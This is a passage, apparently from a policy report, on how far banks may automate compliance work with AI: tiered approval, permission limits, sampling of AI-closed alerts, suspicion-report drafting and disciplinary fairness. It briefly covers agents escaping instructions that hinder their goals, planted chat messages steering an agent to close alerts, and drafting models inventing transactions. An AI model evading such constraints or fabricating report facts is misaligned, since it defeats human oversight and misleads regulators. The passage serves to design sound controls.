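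Canada's levels apply to a whole system, which becomes awkward when one agent can read a chat, close an alert and file a report. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for AI agents that help financial firms respond to cyberattacks. It instead assigns each action to a tier based on the type of action, its severity, the system's confidence and whether the firm can undo it.

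- Tier 1 covers reversible work such as looking things up, sorting cases and summarising. The agent does this alone.
- Tier 2 covers actions of medium impact, reversible containment measures and draft notifications to regulators. An analyst must countersign.
- Tier 3 covers severe or hardly reversible actions, and those that affect customers or bind the firm towards a regulator. A named person must approve and record the justification.

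In one worked example, an email that appears to come from a client asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent suspects impersonation, with medium severity and a confidence of 0.71, and recommends holding the payment and drafting a report to the regulator. That severity and confidence put the case in Tier 2, and the firm can undo both actions. But if the email is genuine, the hold delays a real client's money, and the same design puts actions that affect customers in Tier 3. The tier therefore depends on which criterion takes precedence, and a firm has to decide that before such a case arises.

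Five criteria emerge from these schemes. The first is the effect on a person, since losing a job matters more than an extra entry in an analyst's queue. The second, reversibility, is related but separate. A bank can restore a trader's access within minutes, but the rumour that the trader was suspended may last for years. The third is legal force, which distinguishes a draft from a filing. A text is harmless while it stays on the bank's server but has consequences once the FCA receives it, even if the bank corrects it an hour later.

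The remaining two criteria concern the AI system. Its error rate should be measured on the firm's own cases, because a system that does well on American equity chats may do badly on chats from a London oil desk. Fatouros and colleagues instead use the system's confidence, which is a weaker measure. A confidence score of 0.71 is useful only if about 71 of every 100 outputs with that score are correct, and a firm has to check that for itself.

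Ease of checking is the criterion firms are most likely to overlook. Anybody can verify the price in a transaction report in seconds by comparing it with the trade. But to verify a summary of a week's messages, an analyst has to read the messages, which is the work the summary was meant to save. IOSCO is concerned about complex and opaque systems for the same reason, since their faults are harder to spot and trace.

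The criteria often conflict, so a firm needs a rule for combining them. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose one that they developed at Santander's AI research lab. They score a job role between 0 and 1 on four risks: loss of expert know-how, loss of resilience, regulatory exposure and loss of trust. The regulatory score, for instance, is

RE = 0.4 × CQ + 0.4 × JU + 0.2 × RV,

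where CQ stands for the consequences of the decision, JU for the demands of the jurisdiction and RV for the cost of bringing people back later. After a first gate that asks whether automation brings a net benefit of at least 15%, a role must score below 0.70 on each of the four risks. If it does, its weighted average must also stay below 0.60. A role that scores 0.65 four times clears every gate but fails on the average, and goes to human supervision.

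Separate gates are better than adding up points, because three good scores can't offset a very bad one. The weights are less convincing, because they come from a consensus among the lab's own experts and the lab tried the protocol only on stylised roles. A role that fails on regulatory exposure becomes "hybrid", meaning that AI executes and a human supervises, while one that fails on trust becomes "augment", where the human decides. This is backwards for dismissals in the EU, where regulation requires a person to decide.

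For the trader's case, a simpler rule is enough: the strictest criterion determines the tier. The following table is an illustration that uses the three tiers from Fatouros and colleagues. No regulator has approved it.

| Step | What the system would do | Tier | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Transcribe calls, match chats with trades | 1 | The bank can redo the work at any time |
| Alert | Raise an alert | 1 | An analyst sees it before anything happens to the trader |
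| Alert | Close an alert | 1, with random checks | The bank can reopen the case, but nobody notices a wrong closure |
| Investigation | Search the chats | 1 | The originals stay available |
| Investigation | Summarise the chats for the file | 2 | The analyst can check the summary only against the chats |
| Finding | Propose that the trader broke a rule | 3 | Discipline may follow from it |
| Decision | Draft a suspicion report | 2 | The draft has no legal force |
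| Decision | Send the report, suspend or dismiss the trader | 3 | The effects are serious and hard to undo |
| Record | Log outputs and versions | 1 | The work is routine and easy to check |
| Appeal | Put the file in order | 2 | A missing message could decide the appeal |
| Appeal | Recommend an outcome | 3 | The trader has no further step inside the bank |

Two rows depart from the research design, which would let the agent summarise and sort cases alone. An analyst can usually check a summary of a cyberattack against server logs, but no log records what someone meant by "I wouldn't be holding that over the weekend". An analyst should therefore read the chat and countersign the summary before others rely on it. Closing alerts stays in Tier 1 because the filter would save hardly any time if an analyst had to countersign every closure.

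### Turning a level into a limit

A firm has to build an automation tier into what the system can do, because a written policy alone doesn't restrain software. This is the idea behind bounded automation, in which the firm confines a system to stated tasks, data, actions and thresholds, and makes it hand anything outside those limits to a person.

The basic control is a list of allowed actions, with everything else blocked. In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, every task starts with a digital permit that records who started the task, which tools the agent may use, which data it may see and when the permit expires. Each component checks the permit before acting. If the permit is missing, the component refuses, and the system logs the refusal. When an agent passes work to another agent, the permit can become narrower but never broader. For example, an agent whose permit covers one trading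 desk's chats can't get human resources files by asking a second agent to fetch them.

Limiting an agent's permissions constrains it much more reliably than giving it instructions. A bank could write "never send a report without approval" into the text that guides its agent, and the agent would probably almost always comply. But Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an agent may escape constraints that hinder its goal. An agent without the password to the FCA's reporting system can't file a report, however it interprets its instructions. The design by Fatouros and colleagues follows this logic, as the file that describes the organisation to the agent never grants permissions.

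Firms already use such limits in cybersecurity. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that an FCA review in September 2026 listed firms' guardrails for the most advanced AI, including restricted permissions, human approval for higher-risk actions and controls on access to sensitive systems. Some firms began with a few targeted uses to test whether they were ready for more.

Permissions don't stop an agent from taking an allowed action for a bad reason. Somebody could plant a false message in a chat so that the agent closes an alert, and the closure would pass every permission check. Confidence thresholds catch some of these cases by sending doubtful ones to a person. In the trader's case, the bank might let the system close an alert only if it estimates the chance of misconduct at less than 1%. Even if that estimate is accurate, a thousand alerts just under the threshold would include about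 ten real cases. A planted message may also make the system very confident that there was no misconduct.

Much therefore depends on who assigns the tier. In the research design, the main agent assigns it, so the system being controlled determines how much control it needs. Fatouros and colleagues plan to test its assignments against cases labelled by people, with a pass mark of 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect. They require the system to refuse every attempt at forbidden access. The lower pass mark for assigning tiers would allow some actions to be placed in too low a tier, and neither test has been run yet. A bank could avoid part of the problem by fixing the tier of its most serious actions in ordinary code, so that sending a report is always Tier 3 regardless of the agent's assessment.

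Where sign-off is required, the approval should apply to one exact version of the text and lapse if anything changes. Otherwise, an analyst could approve a draft at noon, the agent could improve the wording at one o'clock, and the bank would send a text that no one had approved.

A stop function lets a person halt the system. Nathanail compares it to the kill switches and circuit breakers that markets already have, and says that supervisors expect firms to show they can use one. Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not undo those already taken, and the bank must then do the agent's work itself. If software has been closing nine in ten alerts for three years, and the analysts who used to do it have left, a large backlog will build up within days. A manager who foresees that backlog will hesitate to stop the system, so a stop function needs a tested fallback, with people who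 still know how to do the job.

Finally, a firm needs rules for moving a task to another tier. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose reviewing automated roles quarterly and forecasting when each will cross its threshold. In their example, the regulatory score is 0.62 and rises by 0.05 a year. Their protocol projects scores one, three and five years ahead and requires a new assessment at year three, when the projected score is 0.77. At that rate, though, the score passes the 0.70 threshold after about nineteen months, so the quarterly reviews matter more than the forecast.

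A missed case, a new model version or a change in the law should be enough to restrict a system the same day. Loosening its limits should take longer and require fresh tests and approval from somebody who does not run the system. Fatouros and colleagues build in part of this process. An operator may install an extension that needs new permissions, but it stays switched off until the operator explicitly approves it and the log records the approval.

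### What the FCA found in October 2026

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI, with 20 short case studies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses that the examples create no new requirements. They still indicate what a supervisor is likely to ask about levels of automation.

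Good practice includes setting a clear risk appetite, which is a statement of how much risk, and what kind, the board will accept. According to National Law Review, it should guide decisions on where and how a firm deploys AI. Freshfields reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, similarly asks boards in its sound practices to align AI adoption with their risk appetite.

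A risk appetite can easily be too vague to help anyone set a threshold, as in "We have a low appetite for compliance risk." A limit such as "We accept at most one wrongly closed alert in a thousand" is more useful because a firm can test it. The FCA also looks for defined escalation triggers, and this kind of limit can serve as one. If a check finds more misses than the board accepted, the case goes to a senior manager and the system is no longer allowed to close alerts on its own.

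The examples of poor practice are mostly about timing. National Law Review reports that some firms deployed AI tools before setting up governance. When risks emerged, nobody had a clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, and the late fixes left gaps in accountability. Legal 500 reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called this the wrong way round. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that other firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. One firm did better by having an independent ethics panel review proposed uses before deployment.

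Governance of surveillance software can easily come too late. For example, a bank might buy a tool that only ranks alerts, so committee review seems unnecessary. Six months later, an update lets the tool close the lowest-ranked alerts, and someone turns this feature on during a busy week. The tool has moved from Tier 2 to Tier 1 without a decision by anyone responsible for it. By then, the bank may have no record of how many alerts analysts used to reopen, and so nothing to compare the tool with.

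Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) suggests that a firm with limited AI autonomy and substantial human involvement may reasonably treat parts of the guidance as less relevant, but that the FCA will probably expect more as a system's autonomy and the firm's dependence on it increase. The FCA also wants firms' incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable for setting tiers, because an error that an analyst catches at the last moment would have gone out one tier lower.

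### Checking the cases that AI closes alone

When the system closes alerts by itself, the firm has to rely on samples. Suppose the system closes 50,000 alerts in a year, and an experienced analyst rereads a random sample of 300 and finds that the system was right every time.

Even with no errors in the sample, the firm could have closed hundreds of alerts wrongly. If the true share of wrong closures is p, the chance that 300 random closures contain no wrong one is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But with 50,000 closures, a rate just under 1% would still mean about 500 alerts that should have reached an analyst.

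Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this bound. To show that no more than about 50 of the 50,000 closures were wrong, the analyst would need a sample of around 3,000 with no errors. To be confident that fewer than five were wrong, the bank would have to reread about 22,500, nearly half of the total. If the first sample of 300 contains one error, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or nearly 800 cases.

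These figures assume that the analyst recognises every wrong closure. If the analyst overlooks half of them, perhaps because the system's reason for closing appears at the top of the screen, the bound doubles to about 1,000. The analyst should therefore judge the case before seeing that reason. The sample must also be random. A bank can add extra cases from just below the threshold, where errors are likely, but it should calculate their error rate separately.

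Insider dealing is a harder problem because it is rare. Suppose only 50 of the 50,000 alerts concern real misconduct and the system closes all 50. It has missed every real case, yet its miss rate among closures is 0.1%, and a sample of 300 closures would contain no miss about 74% of the time. The system would even be within the risk appetite of a board that set its limit at one wrong closure in a thousand.

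The bank needs a second test that measures how many real cases the system catches. It can feed the system old cases with a known outcome, or invented ones, without telling the people who run it. If the system passes 60 out of 60 such cases to an analyst, the bank can be 95% confident that the system would miss no more than about 5% of similar cases. This result doesn't extend to kinds of misconduct that nobody has caught yet, because the bank doesn't know to test for them.

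The bank can also build up its sample over time. At 300 closures a month, it reaches 3,000 after ten months, provided that the system stays the same. After a major update, the old results describe a model that is no longer in use. The FCA's examples of good practice include managing suppliers so that the firm can plan for model updates. This is essential for sampling, because the bank can't rely on its figures if a supplier changes the model without notice.

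### When approval becomes automatic

One objection to all of these schemes is that a tier describes how a firm designed the process, but people may work quite differently. A reviewer who clicks "confirm" without properly checking the output still satisfies, on paper, any tier that requires sign-off.

This objection is serious, and it is stronger when the system is accurate. If a system is right in 199 of 200 cases and an analyst reviews forty a day, the analyst will see on average one error in a five-day week. Someone who approves everything unread will be right 99.5% of the time and finish early, while a careful colleague will look slow on the four days without an error.

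IOSCO acknowledges that overseers may rely too much on AI and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will at some point stop exercising independent judgment, and say firms must counter it through training and the way they organise work. Travers Smith's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drawing on the Mills Review, states that existing governance rules are broadly adequate while a person acts as operator, collaborator or decision-maker, but come under strain once people merely approve.

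Some formal schemes make matters worse by giving credit for the mere presence of a human step. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues calculate the share of a process's working time that AI has taken over, and issue a warning at 80%. The warning disappears if regulation requires human involvement at any one step. In their loan example, the system handles four of five steps, and human supervision of the fifth cancels the warning. The calculation does not account for how carefully the supervisor reviews each application.

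The idea of levels also has a more basic weakness. It assumes a single loop with a person either inside or outside it, but a bank has several. The analyst approves cases, a manager sets the threshold that determines which cases the analyst sees, and a committee chooses the software. If the manager raises the threshold for alerts, hundreds of messages may disappear from the analyst's queue while the level of automation appears unchanged. A person who appears to be in the loop may therefore have less influence over the outcome than someone who last worked on the system months earlier.

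Tiers are useful despite this objection. Even with a lazy analyst, human-in-the-loop review differs from human-on-the-loop review because an unopened case stays undecided, and somebody will eventually ask about it. Permissions apply whether or not anyone pays attention, so an agent that can't access the FCA's reporting system at night won't file anything then.

A bank should assign the tier according to what reviewers actually do. Review times and override rates show part of this, and the bank can learn more by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal. If analysts approve week-long chats in twelve seconds and miss most of the planted errors, the bank should treat the step as having no human review. If the action is harmless enough, it can go in Tier 1, with sampling in place of sign-off. Otherwise, the bank must reduce the number of cases until a person can read them. Adding a second approver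 would probably do little good, because each may assume that the other has read the chat.

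## How far may AI go in preparing reports to regulators?

In the trader's case, a person had to approve the suspicion report before the bank sent it. The bank couldn't apply the same rule to its transaction reports because a large bank sends many millions of them a year. Transaction reports are also easier to check, because the bank can confirm from its records that it sold 500 shares at a certain price at 10:42. In a suspicion report, the bank states that somebody may have committed a crime, which nobody can confirm from records when the bank files the report.

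### Factual reports

MiFIR, an EU regulation that the UK kept after Brexit, requires investment firms in the EU and the UK to report most trades in shares, bonds and related derivatives by the end of the next working day. Software copies dozens of details from the trading system, converts them into standard codes and sends the file, usually before anyone has looked at it. Checks take place around this process and after it.

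The first is validation, in which the regulator's system rejects a report with a missing field or an impossible code but accepts a well-formed report that is wrong, such as one that gives a price in pounds when the trade was in pence.

Reconciliation finds more of these errors. MiFIR's technical standards require firms to regularly compare their traders' own records with a sample of what the regulator received. The firm has to check trades against reports to find any reports it never sent, and check reports against trades to find some that it should not have sent. If it checks only its own copy of the file, it will miss any damage that occurred in transmission.

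When a firm discovers an error, it must promptly tell the regulator, cancel the wrong reports and send correct ones. This can be a huge job because a software fault can cause the same error in many reports. In March 2019 the FCA fined UBS £27.6 million for 135.8 million reporting errors over nearly ten years. UBS had filed incomplete or inaccurate reports, or none, for about 86.7 million trades, and had reported another 49.1 million that it didn't need to report. The FCA criticised how the bank managed changes to its systems, maintained its reference data and tested whether its reports were complete and accurate.

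AI can do much of this work, because nothing in the process requires a person to judge each report. It can look for odd values or suggest how to report a new type of derivative. But a firm would be unwise to let a language model fill in the fields of every report. A model that misreads one trade in two thousand, with no clear pattern, is much harder to catch than a faulty rule, which gets the same type of trade wrong every time and will probably show up even in a small sample. The firm could instead let the model propose a rule, have a specialist test it, and run the rule in ordinary code.

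Prudential returns, the periodic reports on a bank's capital, liquidity and loans, also need an officer's sign-off. In the US, a bank's chief financial officer and several directors attest that the quarterly Call Report is correct to the best of their knowledge. In the UK, a named senior manager is responsible for the integrity of a bank's regulatory reporting. No officer can recalculate thousands of figures, so the signature's reliability depends on how the return was prepared. Before signing, the officer should see whether the return matches the accounts, why any figure has moved sharply, and which known errors remain. Some figures depend on judgement, such as how much of a troubled loan the bank will recover. If AI estimates that amount, somebody who understands the loan should be able to defend the estimate.

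### What a suspicion report requires

Most suspicion reports concern money laundering. US banks send them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and UK firms send theirs to the National Crime Agency. A bank that suspects market abuse files a separate report under other rules.

The threshold for reporting is low. A US bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve certain kinds of wrongdoing. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that suspicion means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist. A bank must therefore form a view about a transaction without needing to prove wrongdoing.

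Suppose a restaurant owner in Ohio deposits $9,600 in cash on Monday, $9,400 on Wednesday and $9,800 on Friday. US banks report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting deposits to avoid that report is a crime known as structuring. The owner may be structuring, or the restaurant's insurer may cover no more than $10,000 in cash on the premises, so the owner goes to the bank whenever the safe gets close to that limit.

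Software has detected suspicious transactions for decades, and authorities encourage its use. In a proposed rule on anti-money-laundering programmes, FinCEN (2026) invites firms to consider machine learning and generative AI but doesn't require any particular technology. UK law requires firms to monitor their customers' transactions but doesn't prescribe the tools. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets firms outsource much of the work, but the firm itself must approve the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions.

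**Triage.** A person or system then decides which alerts to investigate. US authorities have recently reduced the manual work they expect. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies said in answers to common questions that a bank need not carry out a separate review after filing a suspicious activity report to see whether the activity has continued, and may rely on its normal monitoring (OCC, 2025). It also need not document a decision not to report. An official of the FDIC, one of the banking agencies, explained that banks don't have to look through the information manually if their automated system doesn't flag it (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). This saves time, but a bank that lets AI close alerts still needs some record of the closures to test whether the AI was right.

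A suspicious activity report includes a narrative that explains who did what, when, where and how. A bank asked the OCC whether software could write these narratives for structuring cases, and *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019) permits it, provided the reports contain everything the form and FinCEN's guidance require. The bank planned to fill in the narrative from existing data, such as account numbers, dates, branches and any text a branch employee had written. A language model is less constrained than a template and can add a deposit that never happened.

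**Filing.** The same letter goes further and allows the bank to file a structuring report from an alert alone, with no manual investigation. The bank had proposed several safeguards:

- An investigator takes over if the customer has an earlier suspicion report, if another type of alert appears, or if there are signs of other high-risk activity, such as wires to certain countries.
- Any new alert within 90 days of the report leads to a manual review of both the old and the new transactions.
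- A request from law enforcement for the underlying data has the same effect.
- Staff review a sample of the filed reports and amend those that lack information.

The OCC's reasoning depends on the type of suspicion. A series of cash deposits just under the reporting threshold can give an objective reason to suspect structuring, and software can recognise the pattern from amounts and dates. Other reports require more judgement. If a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is unusual for the customer, the bank must examine the available facts and consider whether there is a reasonable explanation. A retired teacher who unexpectedly sends $40,000 abroad may be buying a flat, helping a daughter or paying a fraudster, and the bank can't tell which from the amount alone.

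In granting permission, the OCC did not decide whether the process met FinCEN's parallel rules, or whether automated reports qualify for the legal protection that banks normally have against lawsuits over their reports. It also refused to promise to overlook violations during the trial. Under the 2025 answers, deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report, because the bank needs a reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid the reporting rule. A system that automatically reports the restaurant owner may therefore be lawful, yet still send FinCEN a report it did not need.

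UK law leaves less room for filing reports without human involvement. Under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a firm's nominated officer must consider each internal report in light of the firm's relevant information and determine whether it gives rise to knowledge or suspicion. Software can gather the information and recommend an answer, but the officer must make the decision. The new EU regulation similarly makes a compliance officer responsible for sending reports to the national financial intelligence unit. It also allows automated decisions about customers, but requires meaningful human intervention before a firm refuses or ends a business relationship. The customer can ask for an explanation of such a decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report.

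The step that still needs a person is therefore deciding, after the investigation and before filing, whether the facts amount to suspicion. In the American structuring cases, people have made that judgement in advance by designing the rule and its exceptions. This works as long as the cases are nearly alike.

### How good are the drafts?

Banks have good reason to want help with narratives, since the final stages of a report take between 25 and 315 minutes, according to a FinCEN estimate cited by Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues. In their trials, language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 wrote coherent drafts for simple cases but struggled with several suspects and long transaction histories. The models invented interactions and transactions even when instructed not to, and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved. Current models are much stronger, so these trials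 don't show how often a 2026 model would invent details.

To reduce such errors, *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several AI agents. Some look for particular types of crime, one writes the narrative, and another checks it against the data. Six experienced investigators at a global fintech company rated the drafts. The paper reports that the drafts were 70% complete and saved 61% of the investigators' time.

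Those percentages are less informative than they look. The investigators gave scores from 1 to 5, and the researchers divided the averages by five. An average of 3.06 for efficiency became 61%, although nobody timed the investigators with and without the system. A draft given the lowest score by everyone would have counted as 20% complete. The researchers also describe one component as having "perfect accuracy" because its average rating was 5. They do not give the number of drafts or count the invented and omitted facts. The study shows that six professionals found the drafts moderately useful, but it does not measure how many false statements would reach FinCEN. The hallucination rates above 20–30% mentioned in the paper come from other research, not from tests on suspicion reports.

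*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) reports clearer measurements for an earlier step, deciding whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate an alert. The system must cite evidence for its reasons. It then changes a fact, such as removing a link to a risky counterparty, and checks whether the recommendation changes sensibly. On synthetic data, the full system performed better overall than a language model alone and reached an F1 score of 0.62 for escalations. F1 combines the share of escalations that were right with the share of alerts needing escalation that the system found. If the two shares were equal, the system would miss 38 of every 100 alerts that needed escalation.

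The same system scored 0.98 for citation validity but only 0.88 for whether the evidence supported its claims. A reviewer who checks only that a cited document exists would miss some errors. In the restaurant case, a draft could cite the correct bank statement but wrongly state that the owner made all three deposits on one day.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports this kind of subtle error in a system that one financial institution uses to find money mules, whose accounts pass on criminals' money. The system uses a language model to explain why it flagged an account. Some explanations sounded plausible but misrepresented the evidence, despite restrictions in the prompt and periodic human review.

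One remedy is to block any claim that the system can't trace to its data. *SCAFDS* (2026) describes a design in which each statement about a suspicious transaction must correspond to a transaction that contributed enough to the fraud model's score. This should prevent many invented claims. But a large contribution shows only that the model relied on the transaction, and the model may have been wrong to do so. The check also doesn't detect missing facts. If the restaurant owner told the branch about the insurance limit and the draft leaves that out, every sentence in the draft can still pass.

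Omissions are also harder for a human reviewer to catch. An investigator can check a false date against the statement, but will notice that the insurance limit is missing only if they already know about it or read the whole file. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of the research, calls for evaluations that measure completeness, fidelity to the evidence and automation bias as well as accuracy. A bank could run such an evaluation on its own closed cases. Before seeing the draft, an investigator would list the facts the report must contain, including those in the customer's favour. A second investigator would then check every statement in the draft against the file. This would give the bank separate error rates for invented and omitted facts.

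### Too many reports or too few

Banks have long had reasons to report too much. US law generally protects a bank from a lawsuit if it reports an innocent customer, who normally never finds out, but the bank may face a large penalty if it fails to report a criminal. The time it takes to write a report has been the main limit on this defensive reporting, and AI could eliminate most of that time.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 alerts a year, of which 2,000 concern real crime. Its investigators report 5,000 alerts, including 1,600 of the real cases. If the bank instead lets AI write and file a report on every alert, it reports all 2,000 real cases, but it sends 95,000 extra reports to include 400 more real cases, or about 240 reports for each one. The bank saves money on investigators, but the authorities have to sort the extra reports. Innocent customers behind the other 98,000 alerts may also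 suffer, since banks sometimes close accounts after repeated reports.

The extra reports may be useful. Police search the database by name, and a report that looks pointless today may connect two accounts in an investigation next year. Software can also search a large collection far more cheaply than people can read it. But these benefits mainly support sending structured transaction data, which doesn't require the bank to write narratives saying it suspects 98,000 innocent people.

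Missing too much suspicious activity is at least as serious. In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay US authorities about $3 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering programme, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN. According to prosecutors, its automated monitoring left out 92% of transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, over about six years. A better language model for drafting reports would have made no difference, because the unmonitored transactions never produced an alert.

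US policy is moving away from high filing volumes. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Offers Relief to Banks on ‘Overwhelming’ SARs Filings* (2025) reports that the October 2025 answers aim to reduce unnecessary filings. In its proposed programme rule of April 2026, FinCEN acknowledges that no firm can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. The proposal distinguishes between establishing a programme, meaning designing it properly, and maintaining it, meaning carrying it out. A bank that has established its programme properly would generally face serious action only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. One example FinCEN gives is a monitoring system that misses material volumes or types of transactions.

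The proposal also rewards the use of AI to some extent. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that, when considering action against a bank, the agency's director would take into account whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness, and how far it provides highly useful information to law enforcement. A bank that used AI to file 95,000 poor reports would do poorly on both factors. Responsible experiments with new technology would not, by themselves, expose a firm to additional risk of serious action.

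This was still a proposal in the autumn of 2026. In September, American Banker's sponsored webinar *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advised banks on what to do before a final rule. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026), the new requirements would take effect twelve months after FinCEN issues the final rule and would not reform suspicious activity reports themselves. A separate proposal of 17 November covers what banks must find out about the owners of corporate customers. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

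### When the vendor's system is wrong

Many banks buy their monitoring software, and a vendor's update can cause missed alerts or false narratives. The bank generally remains liable because the law places the reporting duty on it. The bank also chooses the vendor, knows its customers and can stop using the system. If a bank could pass on its liability by buying software, it would have little reason to test what it bought, and the regulator would have to pursue a company it might not supervise.

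The new EU regulation makes this explicit. A firm remains fully liable for work it outsources, and in most cases it can't outsource the reporting of suspicions at all. MiFIR has an unusual exception for transaction reports. If a firm reports through an approved reporting mechanism, which is a licensed intermediary, the intermediary is responsible for errors attributable to it, though the firm must still take reasonable steps to verify the reports. The exception makes sense because the regulator also supervises the intermediary, but it doesn't supervise most AI vendors.

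Testing a vendor's model is difficult when the vendor keeps the code and training data secret. The main US guidance on this subject changed on 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks should understand a vendor's model, validate it, normally before first use, and monitor its results, even if they can't see everything inside it. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

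However, the guidance covers only part of a modern reporting system. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes simple fixed rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly. In the restaurant case, the guidance would cover a machine-learning score for the customer, but not the rule that flags the three deposits or the language model that writes the narrative, which is the part most likely to invent a fact.

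This doesn't exempt the language model from control, since the agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to cover it. The guidance is not enforceable and is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but supervisors can act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. In its April proposal, published shortly before the revision, FinCEN shared the industry's concern that the existing principles could be too burdensome and poorly suited to financial crime. *SCAFDS*, published in May, still presents its design as meeting the 2011 guidance, which the agencies had replaced the month before.

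Individual officers can be liable as well as their firms. In 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, for failures that included not reporting suspicious activity. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. In the UK, a nominated officer who receives an internal report and fails to pass on a suspicion can face up to five years in prison. An officer can be liable without actually suspecting anything if there were reasonable grounds for suspicion, so one who doesn't read the file before approving an AI's recommendation to close a case may be liable if the file contained such grounds. A contract with the AI vendor may let the bank recover some of its losses, but it can't transfer the officer's criminal liability.

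## How far may AI go in disciplining staff?

A bank must keep a suspicion report secret from the person named in it, but to discipline an employee fairly, it must tell them what they are accused of. In the trader's case, the bank may have to confront the trader with the message to the friend without revealing that it has reported the message to the FCA.

### What a fair process needs

In a fair process, the employee learns what the allegation is, sees the evidence, has a chance to answer, faces a decision-maker with an open mind and can appeal. In Great Britain these elements come from a statutory code by Acas, the public body for workplace disputes. A tribunal can raise an employee's compensation by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably ignored the code. Since *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), tribunals have also asked whether the employer genuinely believed that the employee was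 guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief and had investigated reasonably. The belief doesn't have to be correct, but a manager who has read only an AI-generated score and summary will struggle to show reasonable grounds for it, and perhaps even to show that the belief was their own.

AI can weaken each element, starting with notice. An alert such as "insider-dealing risk 0.91" doesn't specify which rule the trader allegedly broke or how, so it is not an allegation. Somebody has to turn it into a sentence the trader can deny, such as "On Thursday afternoon you told a friend that our client was about to issue a profit warning." If nobody does, the hearing can shift from insider dealing to careless language to the trader's general attitude.

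Access to evidence is harder to protect. The bank may hand over every message the software selected and still leave out the discussion of crude oil, because the software didn't classify it as relevant. A suspended trader can't log in to look for it. The scoring method may also be a vendor's trade secret. Teachers in Houston met this obstacle when they wanted to check their performance scores.

An employee's chance to answer an allegation is worth most before anyone has formed a view. If the AI system drafts the finding before the interview, the investigator will tend to use the interview to test the draft. Constant monitoring also lets an employer collect hundreds of small incidents over several years, and a trader who can explain a message from last week probably cannot explain a joke from 2023.

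A disciplinary panel is less impartial when its file begins with "Recommended sanction: dismissal". The panel may also count the same evidence several times. If one AI system raised the alert, wrote the summary and proposed the sanction, the file seems to contain three reasons to dismiss a trader, but all three may come from a single misread message.

An appeal can repeat the mistake for the same reason. Rerunning the same model does not count as an appeal, even if a different manager does it. The manager who hears the appeal should start from the original chat and should not have taken part in the first decision.

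### The case for using AI in investigations

Employers still have good reasons to use AI here. Suppose the trader sent and received 12,000 messages in the past six months. Reading them at ten seconds each would take an investigator more than 33 hours, so the investigator searches for the client's name and reads perhaps 300. A language model can go through all 12,000. It might find that the trader had used the phrase "over the weekend" to the same friend nine times before, always about oil. A search for the client's name alone would have missed those messages, which are the best evidence in the trader's favour.

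A faster process also helps innocent employees, because three months of suspension, even on full pay, can ruin a trader's reputation with clients, and witnesses forget what they heard. AI can also make sanctions more consistent. If a manager wants to dismiss somebody for a late disclosure, it can show that the bank gave five other people a warning for the same offence. But if managers used to punish junior staff more harshly than senior staff, a system that follows precedent will continue to do so. It may also overlook a good excuse that didn't appear in any earlier case.

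The main objection to having AI draft the report is that whoever drafts it shapes the conclusion, just as a summary can determine how the trader's remark is understood. An investigator who edits a draft accepts its order, selection of facts and conclusion unless there is a reason to change them, whereas one who writes the report from scratch has to decide what the evidence shows before writing each sentence.

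Human investigators also frame their reports, as employers can point out, but a panel can ask an investigator what they left out and why. If the panel asks a language model the same question, the answer may be plausible but have little to do with how the model produced the draft.

The objection is therefore much stronger against using AI to draft findings than against using it to search documents. A bank can get most of the benefit by letting AI search everything and having the investigator write down a provisional view before opening any draft. It can also have the model make the best case for the trader from the same messages, and give it to both the trader and the panel. This takes a few minutes of computing time, though somebody still has to read the result.

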